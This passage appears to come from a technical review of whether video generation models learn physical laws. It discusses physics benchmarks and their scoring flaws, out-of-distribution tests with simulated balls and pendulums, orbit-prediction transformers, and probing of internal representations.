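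With only eight systems, a correlation between realism and physics scores has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant, so these data can't rule out a fairly strong link. The correlation is negative only because of Sora, and among the other seven systems it is about +0.2. Sora scored low partly because it tended to cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which has little to do with physics. Still, the result shows that a model can produce very realistic videos and do badly on this test, so realism alone is poor evidence of accurate physics.

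### Physics-IQ Verified

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the benchmark. Of the 198 reference recordings, 69 had unclear descriptions. Some of these descriptions were false, and others left out information the model needed, such as how fast a ball was rolling. In 59 recordings, something unrelated to the experiment moved and affected the score. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to suit each model and removed the unrelated movement. They also changed the scoring so that each video counts equally. A video's score is now the average of four ratios, one per measure, each capped at 1.

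The six models tested scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Their ranking changed moderately, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Better descriptions alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. A low score on the original benchmark could therefore be the result of an unclear task description.

Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the original descriptions and the new scoring, it was 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, but 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop. A score for a model that runs only on a company's servers may be valid only for the date of the test.

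Newer models do considerably better. On the original benchmark, NVIDIA reports that the largest Cosmos 3 model scores 43.8 when it starts from one frame and 59.7, about double VideoPoet's score, when it starts from a clip. Letting a latent predictor choose the best of several attempts raised the clip score to 63.4. On the verified version, *StrucPhysVideo* (Awomo-WM Team, 2026) reported 45.5 from a single frame, the highest of 17 models in a comparison based on September's results. In November, Chen and colleagues reported 48.1 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

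A combined system scored 53.8. In it, the language model Claude Opus 5 sets up a simulation, a physics engine calculates the motion, and Seedance redraws the result to look real. The improvement over Seedance alone is evidence about the physics engine more than about the video model, and it is surprisingly small. Either the language model often set up the scene wrongly, or much of the missing score depends on details that can't be derived from physical laws, such as the exact friction of a table.

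Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues give MiniMax H3 a score of 28.1, but *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives it 36.4 when it starts from a single frame and 42.9 when it starts from a clip. The video generator LTX-2.5 gained more from the clip, rising from 25.4 to 44.7. We would expect these gains if the models use the earlier frames to work out how fast things are moving.

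Liu and colleagues also checked 100 videos from each of two generators against the recordings by eye. In most of the failures, an event in the recording never happened in the generated video or was replaced by a different one. In one clip, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel reversed and went back onto the table. The overlap score counts this in the same way as a ball that rolls down the panel slightly too slowly, although rolling too slowly is a much less serious mistake.

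### Measuring the motion

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao et al., October 2026) tests video models on 40 tasks that require no recordings. The tasks cover nine areas, from collisions and pendulums to optics, melting ice and soap bubbles. Each has an opening frame, made with an image generator, and a text prompt that describes how the experiment should proceed. Eight models generated four videos per task, for a total of 1,280.

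The difficulty with measuring a generated video is that nobody knows how many centimetres a pixel represents or how many seconds a frame lasts. Gao and colleagues therefore test relationships in which the unknown scales cancel. In one task, a ball leaves the ground at 45° and lands at the same height. If its launch speed is v and gravity is g, its greatest height H and the distance R at which it lands are

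H = v² sin²45° ÷ 2g = v² ÷ 4g

R = v² sin 90° ÷ g = v² ÷ g

so H/R = 1/4, whatever the speed and the strength of gravity. Both quantities are lengths in the same picture, so a program can measure them in pixels, as long as the camera sees the throw from the side.

Suppose a generated ball rises 150 pixels and lands 400 pixels away. H/R is then 0.375, an error of 0.125. The benchmark converts an error e into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

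score = 1 ÷ (1 + e/a)

where a is the error that earns half marks. For this task a is 0.10, so the ball gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1.25) = 0.44. A second score for the same throw checks that the horizontal speed stays constant, that the vertical speed changes at a steady rate, and that the path is a parabola. If the ball gets 0.40 for this, its physics score is the average of the two, or 42 out of 100.

The overall score also includes a consistency score C, from 0 to 100. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, assigns it after checking that the objects persist and that the required event is visible:

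overall score = 0.15 × C + 0.85 × physics score, if C is at least 80

overall score = 0.15 × C, if C is below 80

With C = 100, the ball in the example would get 15 + 0.85 × 42 ≈ 51. No model averaged that high on this task, and the best, MiniMax H3, averaged 39. However, a ball that follows the right curve in uniform slow motion would still get full marks.

The table shows the overall results, the physics scores without the consistency score, and the overall scores on two contrasting tasks.

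| Model | All tasks | Physics score only | Free fall | Communicating vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 29.5 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.9 | 49.1 | 25.8 | 98.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 97.7 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 24.3 | 99.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 22.7 | 93.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 25.8 | 34.4 | 97.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 95.4 |
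| CogVideoX 1.5 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 94.1 |

The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. On free fall, the models averaged 26.61, and about 15 of those points came from the consistency score. Their average physics score was only 13.9. On communicating vessels, where liquid in a U-shaped tube should settle at the same level in both arms, every model scored between 93 and 99.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may do better when a stable arrangement is enough to satisfy the law, as in the U-shaped tube, than when the motion itself must be right. This is plausible, but the two tasks are also scored very differently. For the tube, the error is the difference between the two liquid levels as a fraction of the picture's height, and an error of 1.0 still gets half marks. Suppose a video shows liquid that never moves, with one level higher than the other by a fifth of the picture's height.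 The video would score 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83 for the levels and 1 for being at rest, giving a physics score of 92. If it passed the consistency check with C = 100, its overall score would be 93, about the same as Wan 2.2's. High scores on this task are therefore almost no evidence that the models have learned how liquids settle.

The marking of free fall is much stricter. An object dropped from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over three equal time intervals, and an average error of 10% in the second and third distances halves that part of the score. But strict marking doesn't fully explain the low results. An average of 13.9 corresponds to an error of about 62%, compared with about 74% for a ball falling at constant speed. Unless the program often mismeasured them, most of the generated balls evidently accelerated very differently from real ones, if they accelerated at all.

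Comparisons between models on the same task are more reliable than comparisons between tasks, because the same marking applies to every model. In one task, two charged balls on strings should repel each other and come to rest symmetrically. Seedance and MiniMax scored 98 and 97, and no other model scored above 15. On the reflection of light, Seedance scored 96 and VBVR-Wan2.2 scored almost the same, while four of the other models scored below 5. In another task, a floating block of ice with a stone inside melts, and the water level should fall. No model got any physics points on this task, for most models partly because the clip didn't show the required event clearly enough to pass the check.

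The consistency check has a large effect on the results. About 89% of videos for the easiest tasks passed it, but only 57% of those for the hardest. Without the consistency score, VBVR-Wan2.2 would overtake Cosmos 3 for third place. The check also uses a vision-language model as a judge, which reintroduces the weaknesses that measurement was meant to avoid.

Some kind of consistency check is still necessary. In one task, water should expand by about 9% as it freezes, but the scoring is again so lenient that a video in which the water stays liquid would get a physics score of 96. Wan 2.2 averaged 95.8 on this task, but all four of its videos scored zero on the consistency check.

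In one of two checks on the measurements, Gao and colleagues ran the program on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws exactly. The average physics score was 97.5. This shows that correct motion scores well when it is easy to track, but generated videos are messier, and the test didn't include animations that broke the laws.

Across 917 pairs of videos, the program and a human annotator ranked the two videos the same way 51.6% of the time, counting it as agreement when both gave a tie. Two annotators agreed with each other 56.6% of the time, and a vision-language model asked to directly score the physics agreed with the annotator 43.4% of the time. The program therefore agreed with a person nearly as often as another person did, but people agreed too rarely for this to confirm that its measurements are right. A good measurement of acceleration should also disagree with people who can't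 see small errors.

### More than one right outcome

A recording shows only one way an experiment could have gone. *Physics-IQ* films each experiment twice, but it compares generated videos only with the first take and uses the second to set the maximum score. Li and Wang (2026) argue in *What One Sample Cannot See* that a model can therefore gain points by avoiding a definite prediction.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to end up one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1). A model that has learned this generates each outcome half the time. It matches the recording in half of the cases, for a squared error of 0, and misses by two metres in the rest, for a squared error of 4, so its average is 2. A model that always puts the ball in the middle, the equivalent of a blur in a video, gets a better score because its squared error is always 1, even though the ball never ends up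 there.

The overlap measures favor stillness instead, because two frames without movement count as a perfect match. Suppose there is a 70% chance that something is moving at a given moment, and that a model's best guess at the movement would overlap with the real movement by 0.3. Showing movement scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while showing none scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

Li and Wang tested this by generating videos in two denoising steps instead of the usual 35 or 50, which makes moving objects blur and often stop too soon. CogVideoX's Physics-IQ score still rose from 30.1 to 35.6. To measure error, they propose generating two videos from each starting frame, taking their average distance to the recording, and subtracting half the distance between the two videos. For pixels, they also use the plain distance instead of its square. In the example, the model that generates both outcomes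 then has an error of 1 − ½ = ½, and the model that always generates the middle has an error of 1. On a score calculated this way, all five models they tested did worse with two steps.

They also point out that in 14 of the 66 experiments, the two files from the central camera are identical copies, which makes real events look more repeatable than they are and sets the ceiling too high. Without the copies, the average overlap between takes is about 0.44, so the models are somewhat closer to the true ceiling than they appear from their scores.

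*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tests the spread of outcomes directly. A predictor needs the right spread because a decision often depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a robot can slide a glass along a shelf by two routes, and the glass falls off one time in five on the first and one time in a hundred on the second. A model that always generates the most common outcome would show the glass arriving safely on both. Every video would be physically possible, but the videos would give the robot no reason to choose the safer route.

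The benchmark has 50 scenarios. In 25 of them, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, the true probabilities follow from symmetry or calculation. In the other 25, such as flipping a bottle, researchers can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Eleven models generated 50 videos for each scenario, always from the same image and prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded how each video ended.

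For the scenarios with known probabilities, the error is half the sum of the differences between the generated and true shares. If a coin lands heads in 70% of a model's videos, the error is

½ × (|70 − 50| + |30 − 50|) = 20

The average error across models was 31.2. The best model, Cosmos 3 Super, had an error of 20.5, and the worst, Alibaba's HappyHorse, had an error of 43.1. Perfect models would also show some error with so few videos, but their average error stayed below 9.2 in 99% of simulations. For the scenarios without known probabilities, the models produced between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes on average.

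These averages leave out scenarios in which fewer than 20 of the 50 videos had a readable ending. LTX-2.3's videos showed the largest share of possible outcomes, but its average covers only 72% of the scenarios. Gemini's labels are another source of error. They matched the majority of human viewers for 81% of the videos whose ending was clear to both. If all the mistakes favoured the same outcome, they could add as much as 19 points to the error, a large part of the gap but not all of it.

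Telling the model which outcome to show only partly solves the problem. When Pu and colleagues wrote a specific ending into each prompt, with the endings in the correct proportions across prompts, the errors fell for all four models they tried. But the models produced the requested ending only 38% to 58% of the time. When a language model chose the endings without knowing the probabilities, the errors grew.

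The probabilities should also change when the physical situation does. A pencil balanced upright should fall left half the time, and one that leans left should always fall left. Wan 2.2 made the leaning pencil fall left in only about 59% of the readable videos. Pu and colleagues gave copies of the model extra training on falling pencils, with a different share of left-falling clips for each copy. The copy trained on 20% left-falling clips made the leaning pencil fall left only half the time. The copy trained on 80% always made it fall left, but also made the upright pencil fall left in 98% of the videos. The extra training changed how often pencils fell left overall, but none of the five copies learned to make the direction depend correctly on the lean.

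## Have the models learned laws, or do they imitate what they have seen?

For much of physics, video models may reproduce what usually happened in their training videos without having learned the underlying rule, as the copies of Wan 2.2 did with the falling pencils.

Good predictions on familiar cases can't rule out imitation. Suppose a network is trained on videos of balls rolling at every speed from 1 to 4 metres per second, then tested on a ball rolling at 2.5. If it has learned that a free ball keeps its speed, it will continue the video at 2.5. But a network that continues the most similar training clip will do the same, because some clip has almost exactly that speed. If the test ball rolls at 6 metres per second instead, the network that learned the rule will still predict 6, while the one that imitates will predict 4, the fastest speed in its training clips. An out-of-distribution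 test uses cases like this one, which lie outside the range of the training data.

### Balls outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each video shows a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball launched sideways and falling. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, so the models could not have seen similar footage from the internet. They used a pretrained component only to compress the frames, and checked that it hardly changed the measured speeds.

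A model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and generates the other 29. A program then finds the centre of each ball in every frame and calculates its speed:

error = average of | speed in the generated video − speed in the simulator |

In the training videos, speeds ranged from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. The tests outside these ranges used speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or both. The table shows errors for the rolling ball. The two models trained from scratch used 3 million videos.

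| | Inside the training range | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error alone | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 310 million parameters, from scratch | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| 90 million parameters, from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, pretrained on internet video, then fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Inside the training range, the largest model's error was almost as low as the program could measure. Copying would be enough to explain this, because three million videos spread evenly over speed and size would contain about 1,700 different speeds, and any test speed would be less than 0.001 from one of them.

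Errors were at least ten times as large outside the range as inside it in all three scenarios. Larger models and more data steadily reduced the error inside the range, but not outside it. The 90-million-parameter model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and a still larger model did no better. In the collision scenario, adding a text description of the starting speeds and sizes made the errors outside the range considerably worse.

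These errors are smaller than pure copying would produce. If the test speeds were evenly spread and a third of the tests changed only the ball's size, a model that always used the nearest training speed would have an average error of about 0.7. The generated balls seem to have drifted towards speeds seen in training without always reaching them.

### Signs of copying

Kang and colleagues then designed training sets to test whether the models were copying. In one, every ball moved at a speed of either 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the first frames showed a speed in between, the model tended to speed the ball up or slow it down to match one of the two groups. When the gap was narrower, or the training set included some of the missing speeds, most predictions were right. The collision model also did well on pairs of starting speeds between those in its training data, but badly on pairs outside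 that range.

In another experiment, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and the test balls at 1 to 2.5. A model that had seen only balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. A second model, also trained on mirrored clips of balls moving left, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction right after the given frames, which the laws of motion don't allow. Kang and colleagues suggest that it matched the slow ball to a mirrored clip. Although a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, it moves less than three pixels over the first three frames, so the clips may look similar enough for the model to miss the direction.

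The next experiments tested which similarities matter most. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model received frames showing a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so the red square became a red ball. Similar tests with other attributes gave the order colour, size, speed, shape, with colour the most likely to be kept. Kang and colleagues think the order depends on how many pixels change. Recolouring a square changes all of its pixels, while turning it into a ball mostly changes the corners. When they used a ring and a ball, whose pixels differ much more, the model no longer always kept the colour. This supports their explanation and suggests that the order comes from the training loss and has little to do with physics.

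This is strong evidence that small models trained on narrow data rely on similar cases. But even such a model did not always copy. When speed and size varied continuously instead of taking two extreme values, it usually kept both, even in combinations it had not seen.

Larger training sets did help on a milder test, new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes in which a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and other balls, fall and hit each other. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing, and ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically right. On the unseen combinations, they rejected 67% of the videos from a model trained on six combinations, 18% after training on 30 and 10% after 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from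 that of volume. However, people rejected only 3% of the six-combination model's videos of combinations it had trained on, so a general shortage of data was probably not its main problem.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* cites a second study, by Huberman and colleagues (2026), in which larger video models again failed to extrapolate basic mechanics. But finished video generators may not simply copy the nearest case. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave three open generators a plain opening frame and a prompt specifying a strength of gravity, then measured the acceleration in the video. It depended mostly on the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts. For prompts specifying 5, 7, 9.8, 12 and 15 m/s², CogVideoX produced about 11.4 m/s² every time with one seed and about 7.1 every time with another. Kang's account predicts that the acceleration would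 instead follow the requested value within the familiar range and stay at the edge of that range for requests beyond it.

In five of the eight cases with enough usable clips outside the familiar range, the seed clearly determined the outcome. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because it would combine several consistent but wrong values into one that no single video shows. Still, the result is better evidence about how the models respond to prompts than about whether they have learned laws. A network might have learned how things fall without connecting the word "Jupiter" to a faster fall. The three generators were also fairly old, and many of their clips contained no motion that the program could fit.

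### A lamp under a shaken ceiling

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much better results from models pretrained on large amounts of video. They adapted six such models, including Wan 2.2 and the smallest Cosmos 3, to predict how a hanging lamp moves when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They froze the original weights and trained small additions on 5,206 simulated 12-second videos. They used an ordinary flow-matching loss with no physics term.

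Each model receives the first frame and the ceiling's movement, which is given both as numbers and as a video with the lamp removed. It generates the video in two-second segments. From the second segment on, it also receives the last two seconds of its own output, so the whole video is a rollout.

The lamp hangs from a rigid rod, which makes it a pendulum with a moving pivot. Its equation of motion is

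θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ ÷ L) cos θ

θ is the rod's angle from the vertical, θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes. L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period, and ω² is gravitational acceleration divided by L. The term with sin θ represents gravity pulling the lamp back towards the middle, and the term with ζ = 0.005 represents damping, which slows the lamp very slightly. On the right, u″ is the acceleration of the ceiling, which drives the motion.

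For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, which makes the equation much simpler. The simpler equation leaves out effects that appear in larger swings. Li and colleagues use this difference to divide the physics into three tiers, each with its own test.

*Tier 1, resonance.* A lamp responds most strongly to shaking near its own natural frequency. If r is the frequency of the shaking divided by the natural frequency, then for a point at distance L from the pivot, ignoring damping,

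lamp's movement ÷ ceiling's movement = 1 ÷ |1 − r²|

When the ceiling shakes very slowly, the lamp moves with it. Near the lamp's natural frequency (r = 1) the lamp swings widely, and at twice that frequency (r = 2) it moves a third as far as the ceiling. Li and colleagues measured the ratio of the lamp's movement to the ceiling's in four frequency bands. All six models reproduced the expected pattern, and their ratios at resonance were within 6% of the true ones.

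*Tier 2, the arc of the rod.* The ceiling moves only sideways, so the lamp rises only because the rod holds it on a circle. If the rod has length D and the lamp is a distance x to one side, its height above the lowest point is

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x² ÷ 2D

On a one-metre rod, a 5° swing moves the lamp 9 cm sideways but raises it only 4 mm, about a fifth of a pixel in these videos. A 30° swing moves it 50 cm sideways and raises it 13 cm. The test measures how far the generated lamp strays from the circular path set by the rod. The score is 0 if the lamp stays on the circle and 1 if it moves sideways correctly but never rises. Scores below 0.5 pass. Five of the six models passed on both small and large swings, but SANA-Video 2.0 scored 0.64 on swings of 10° to 30°.

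*Tier 3, the longer period of larger swings.* Because sin θ is smaller than θ, the pull back to the middle is weaker in a wide swing than the simple equation predicts, so the swing takes longer:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀² ÷ 16)

T₀ is the period of a tiny swing and θ₀ is the greatest angle, in radians. A one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds to swing from 10° and back, and 2.15 seconds from 60°, which is 7.1% longer. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the ceiling still and let the lamp go from various angles, so that nothing but the model could set the period. The score is

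η = lengthening in the generated video ÷ true lengthening

If a generated period grew from 2.01 to 2.10 seconds, it would be 4.5% longer and η would be 4.5/7.1 = 0.63. A model passes if its median η is above 0.5, which means it is closer to the real pendulum than to one whose period never changes.

The table shows the average error in the lamp's horizontal position on 400 unseen cases and the tiers that each model passed.

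| Model | Error (mm) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3, after 2 seconds of true motion | Tier 3, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 18.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes, with 3 of 4 seeds |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 22.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 24.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky WM 1.0 | 25.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 | yes | no | no | no |

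Five of the six models passed all three tiers when they first received two seconds of a true swing. Those two seconds contain the longer period, so a model might have passed by continuing it. To check this, Li and colleagues replaced them with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had the period of a small swing. If the models had copied the period, η would have dropped to zero. It dropped by only 0.02 to 0.20, and the difference faded within six seconds.

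The success on the third tier is surprising because the nonlinear effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, compared with 5.8% for the rise along the arc. A model could have ignored this effect and still had a very low loss.

However, a model can pass this tier without going beyond the training range. Most of the nonlinear signal came from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swung past 45°, or about 300 windows if each video counts as six. Learning a weak effect from such rare cases is impressive, but the models didn't have to extrapolate, as they would to predict a speed of 6 after seeing only speeds up to 4.

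### Changing the shaking and the lamp

Two other experiments are more direct evidence against copying. In the first, Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and changed the shaking after six seconds, by halving it, stopping it or switching to a different earthquake. No training video contained such a change. They compared the change in the generated motion with the change that the equation predicts:

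score = size of the error in the change ÷ size of the true change

A lamp that moved rigidly with the ceiling would score 1, and a rollout that ignored the edit would score above 0.74. Li and colleagues counted a rollout as following the edit if it scored below 0.5 and the generated and true changes were positively correlated. Wan's rollouts followed 60 of the 63 edits. Those of four other models followed between 53 and 63, and SANA's followed 27.

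The second experiment used lamps with equivalent lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Li and colleagues calculated the length implied by the timing of each generated swing. If a model had copied the nearest training case, this length would have been 0.81 or 1.51 metres. For Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios, it was always below the training range for the shorter lamp and above it for the longer one. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away from the test lengths.

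The models also received the lamp's length as a number, but they evidently based the period on the picture. Giving Wan the wrong length hardly changed the swing. When two or three lamps of different lengths hung from the same ceiling, each swung with its own period, although every training video had shown only one lamp. Wan also animated a photograph of a real lamp, with timing that matched the equation.

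### Law, state and propagation

Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, HunyuanVideo generated a video in which the lamp stayed there, as if there were no gravity. But when the input was two seconds of true motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. A score for the first video alone would suggest that the model cannot predict how a pendulum moves.

Li and colleagues explain such cases by separating three abilities, any of which can fail while the others work. The first is reproducing the law, the rule f that turns one state into the next. The second is working out the state from the frames; a pendulum's state is its angle and how fast that angle is changing. The third is propagation, carrying the state forward correctly from one stretch of video to the next.

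On this view, HunyuanVideo had learned the law but couldn't determine the lamp's state, because a single frame doesn't show whether the lamp is at rest or moving through that position. Copying could also explain the result. Every training video began with a lamp at rest, hanging straight down. With no shaking and no earlier motion, the most similar training case would be a lamp that stays still. All six models made the lamp swing when it started at 10° or 20°, close to its usual position, but only Wan regularly produced the right kind of swing from 45° and 60°. So the single-frame result fits Kang's account fairly well, although copying the opening of a training video can't explain the correct swing after two seconds of motion.

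To test propagation, Li and colleagues changed the frames that a model received from its own earlier output. Replacing them with true frames removed 61 to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Repeating the last true frame instead, which kept the position but removed the motion, made the error about ten times as large. Redrawing a model's own output as perfectly clean frames hardly helped, so blur was not the main problem. The next window started with the lamp already slightly off in position and timing.

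Each window therefore added its own error to the error carried over from the previous one. The total error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, partly because each window added a small lag that the next one kept. Random, independent errors would have partly cancelled, and their total would have grown with the square root of the number of windows.

*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark with both real and simulated scenes, provides some evidence that propagation is a wider problem. Video models generally did worse when a scene involved several laws in succession than when it involved only one. In scenes with several laws, the position and speed that result from one law are the starting point for the next. But these scenes are also more complicated, so losing track of the state may not fully explain the lower scores.

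The same distinction helps locate a failure that Li and colleagues found in a different system. They trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a tall block that rocks on a shaken floor. When the block rocks back and hits the floor, it should suddenly lose some of its speed. In the generated videos, the drop in speed was only 31% of the true one. Giving the model true frames as history still left the drop below half of the true one, so errors carried over from earlier windows can't be the main cause. True videos kept the full drop after being compressed and restored, so the frame compression wasn't the cause either, and the remaining explanation is that the model hasn't learned the rule for the impact itself.

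Li and colleagues suggest that an impact is too brief to influence training much, whereas the pendulum's longer period affects every swing. V-JEPA's failure to detect impossible collisions may have a similar cause. But video models can learn impacts in at least some conditions. Kang's models, trained on up to 3 million clips that showed little besides collisions, predicted collisions inside their training range almost perfectly.

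### Do the two studies conflict?

Kang and colleagues found models that fell back towards familiar cases, while Li and colleagues found models that went beyond them. The most obvious difference between the studies is pretraining. To test whether it mattered, Li and colleagues trained two more networks from scratch on the lamp videos. One was a small version of Wan, and the other predicted the compressed video directly, without starting from noise.

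On ordinary validation cases, both made about half the error of the adapted Wan. They even passed the third tier after two seconds of true motion. But they failed badly in less familiar situations. From a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither could keep the lamp's shape. With three lamps, both merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had hung in every training video. For lengths outside the training range, they moved beyond the range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for the adapted Wan.

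This is the best available evidence for reconciling the two studies. The model trained from scratch gave excellent results on familiar cases but copied on unfamiliar ones, much as Kang and colleagues had found. But the comparison isn't quite clean, because the models also differed in size. The small Wan had as many trainable parameters as the adapted model, which also used billions of frozen ones.

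Pretraining can't be the full explanation either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which had learned from internet video, and its error outside the training range was more than twice that of their own model. Stable Video Diffusion is older than the generators Li and colleagues used, and the two teams adapted their models differently. Li and colleagues froze the original weights, which protects what a model has already learned. Long fine-tuning on bare coloured balls may have overwritten whatever Stable Video Diffusion had learned about motion, though nobody has tested this.

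The tests also differed in how far they went beyond the training data. Kang's fastest ball moved 50% faster than any in training. Li's longest lamp was 17% longer than any in training, but a pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so the period was only about 8% longer. A model can be reasonably accurate that close to its training range without having learned the exact law.

The lamp models also had more information to work with. The length of the rod is visible in every frame, and the models receive the ceiling's movement throughout the video. The speed of Kang's ball is visible only as a shift of a few pixels between the first frames, and the model has to preserve it from then on. Some of the failures that Kang and colleagues attribute to a missing law might therefore be failures to estimate the state or carry it forward, and their test doesn't distinguish between these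 three causes.

The results are compatible. Kang's experiments show that scale alone is not enough for a model to learn laws from examples, at least when it is trained from scratch on narrow data, while Li's show that video models can do more than imitate the nearest training example. Neither shows that a generator follows the laws of motion as released. Before adaptation, none of Li's six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. A direct comparison would run Kang's test on Li's pretrained models, with the same speeds and the same distance from the training range.

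### Orbits, forces and ellipses

A model may predict new cases accurately without using the law a physicist would use. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths, decades before Isaac Newton explained those paths by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network would learn the force or only the paths. They studied sequence models, not video models. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly.

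The inductive-bias probe, devised by Vafa and colleagues, tests how a trained network learns something new. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's state consists of its mass, the sun's mass, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, and in each one the right answer was a different simple function of this state. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset and looked at its answers for other orbits. If the network organised orbits by their Newtonian state, it should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, whichever function it had just learned. But it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

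They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all. A simple model that received the true state did recover Newton's law from the same kind of data.

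One objection is that the network could hardly have learned the force from positions, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from every test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again did not recover the law.

Similar networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello may instead have learned only as much of the board's state as they needed for that task. After being fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, they often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right.

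Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design of the orbit experiment made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to find. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so before training, neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the lists reflected the true positions only roughly, and a network without accurate distances can't calculate a force that depends on them.

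Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added some noise to the training inputs, so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. It then learned ellipses. With the last 100 positions as input, its latent representations contained the shape and orientation of the orbit almost exactly, but the force less precisely. They obtained the force only by cutting the input to the last two positions. Two are enough in principle because, for a short time step Δ,

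next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which comes from the force, bends the path. A network given only two positions has too little of the path to fit an ellipse well, so it needs something like the force to predict the next position.

This weakens the conclusion that transformers can't learn Newton's law from orbits, although Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. They also read the force out of the network's representations rather than repeating the fine-tuning test. Video models may be prone to fitting the curve too, because most of them use a long stretch of past frames, and a long history favoured curve fitting in the orbit experiment. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the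 one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors in each point. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better far outside the training range, but did not test this.

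## What physical quantities do the networks represent inside?

Liu and colleagues found the force in their orbit network by reading its latent representations instead of its predictions. Researchers do the same with video models, using small models called probes. A probe can detect that a network encodes a ball's speed even if the network never draws the ball correctly.

A video transformer processes a clip in a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's latent representations into new ones. To probe it, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on videos for which a simulator supplies the true speed, and records the representations at every layer. For each layer separately, the researcher then trains a probe to predict the speed from those numbers and tests it on new videos. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

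ŷ = W h + b

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, averaged over the whole clip, and ŷ is the probe's estimate. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constant b. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

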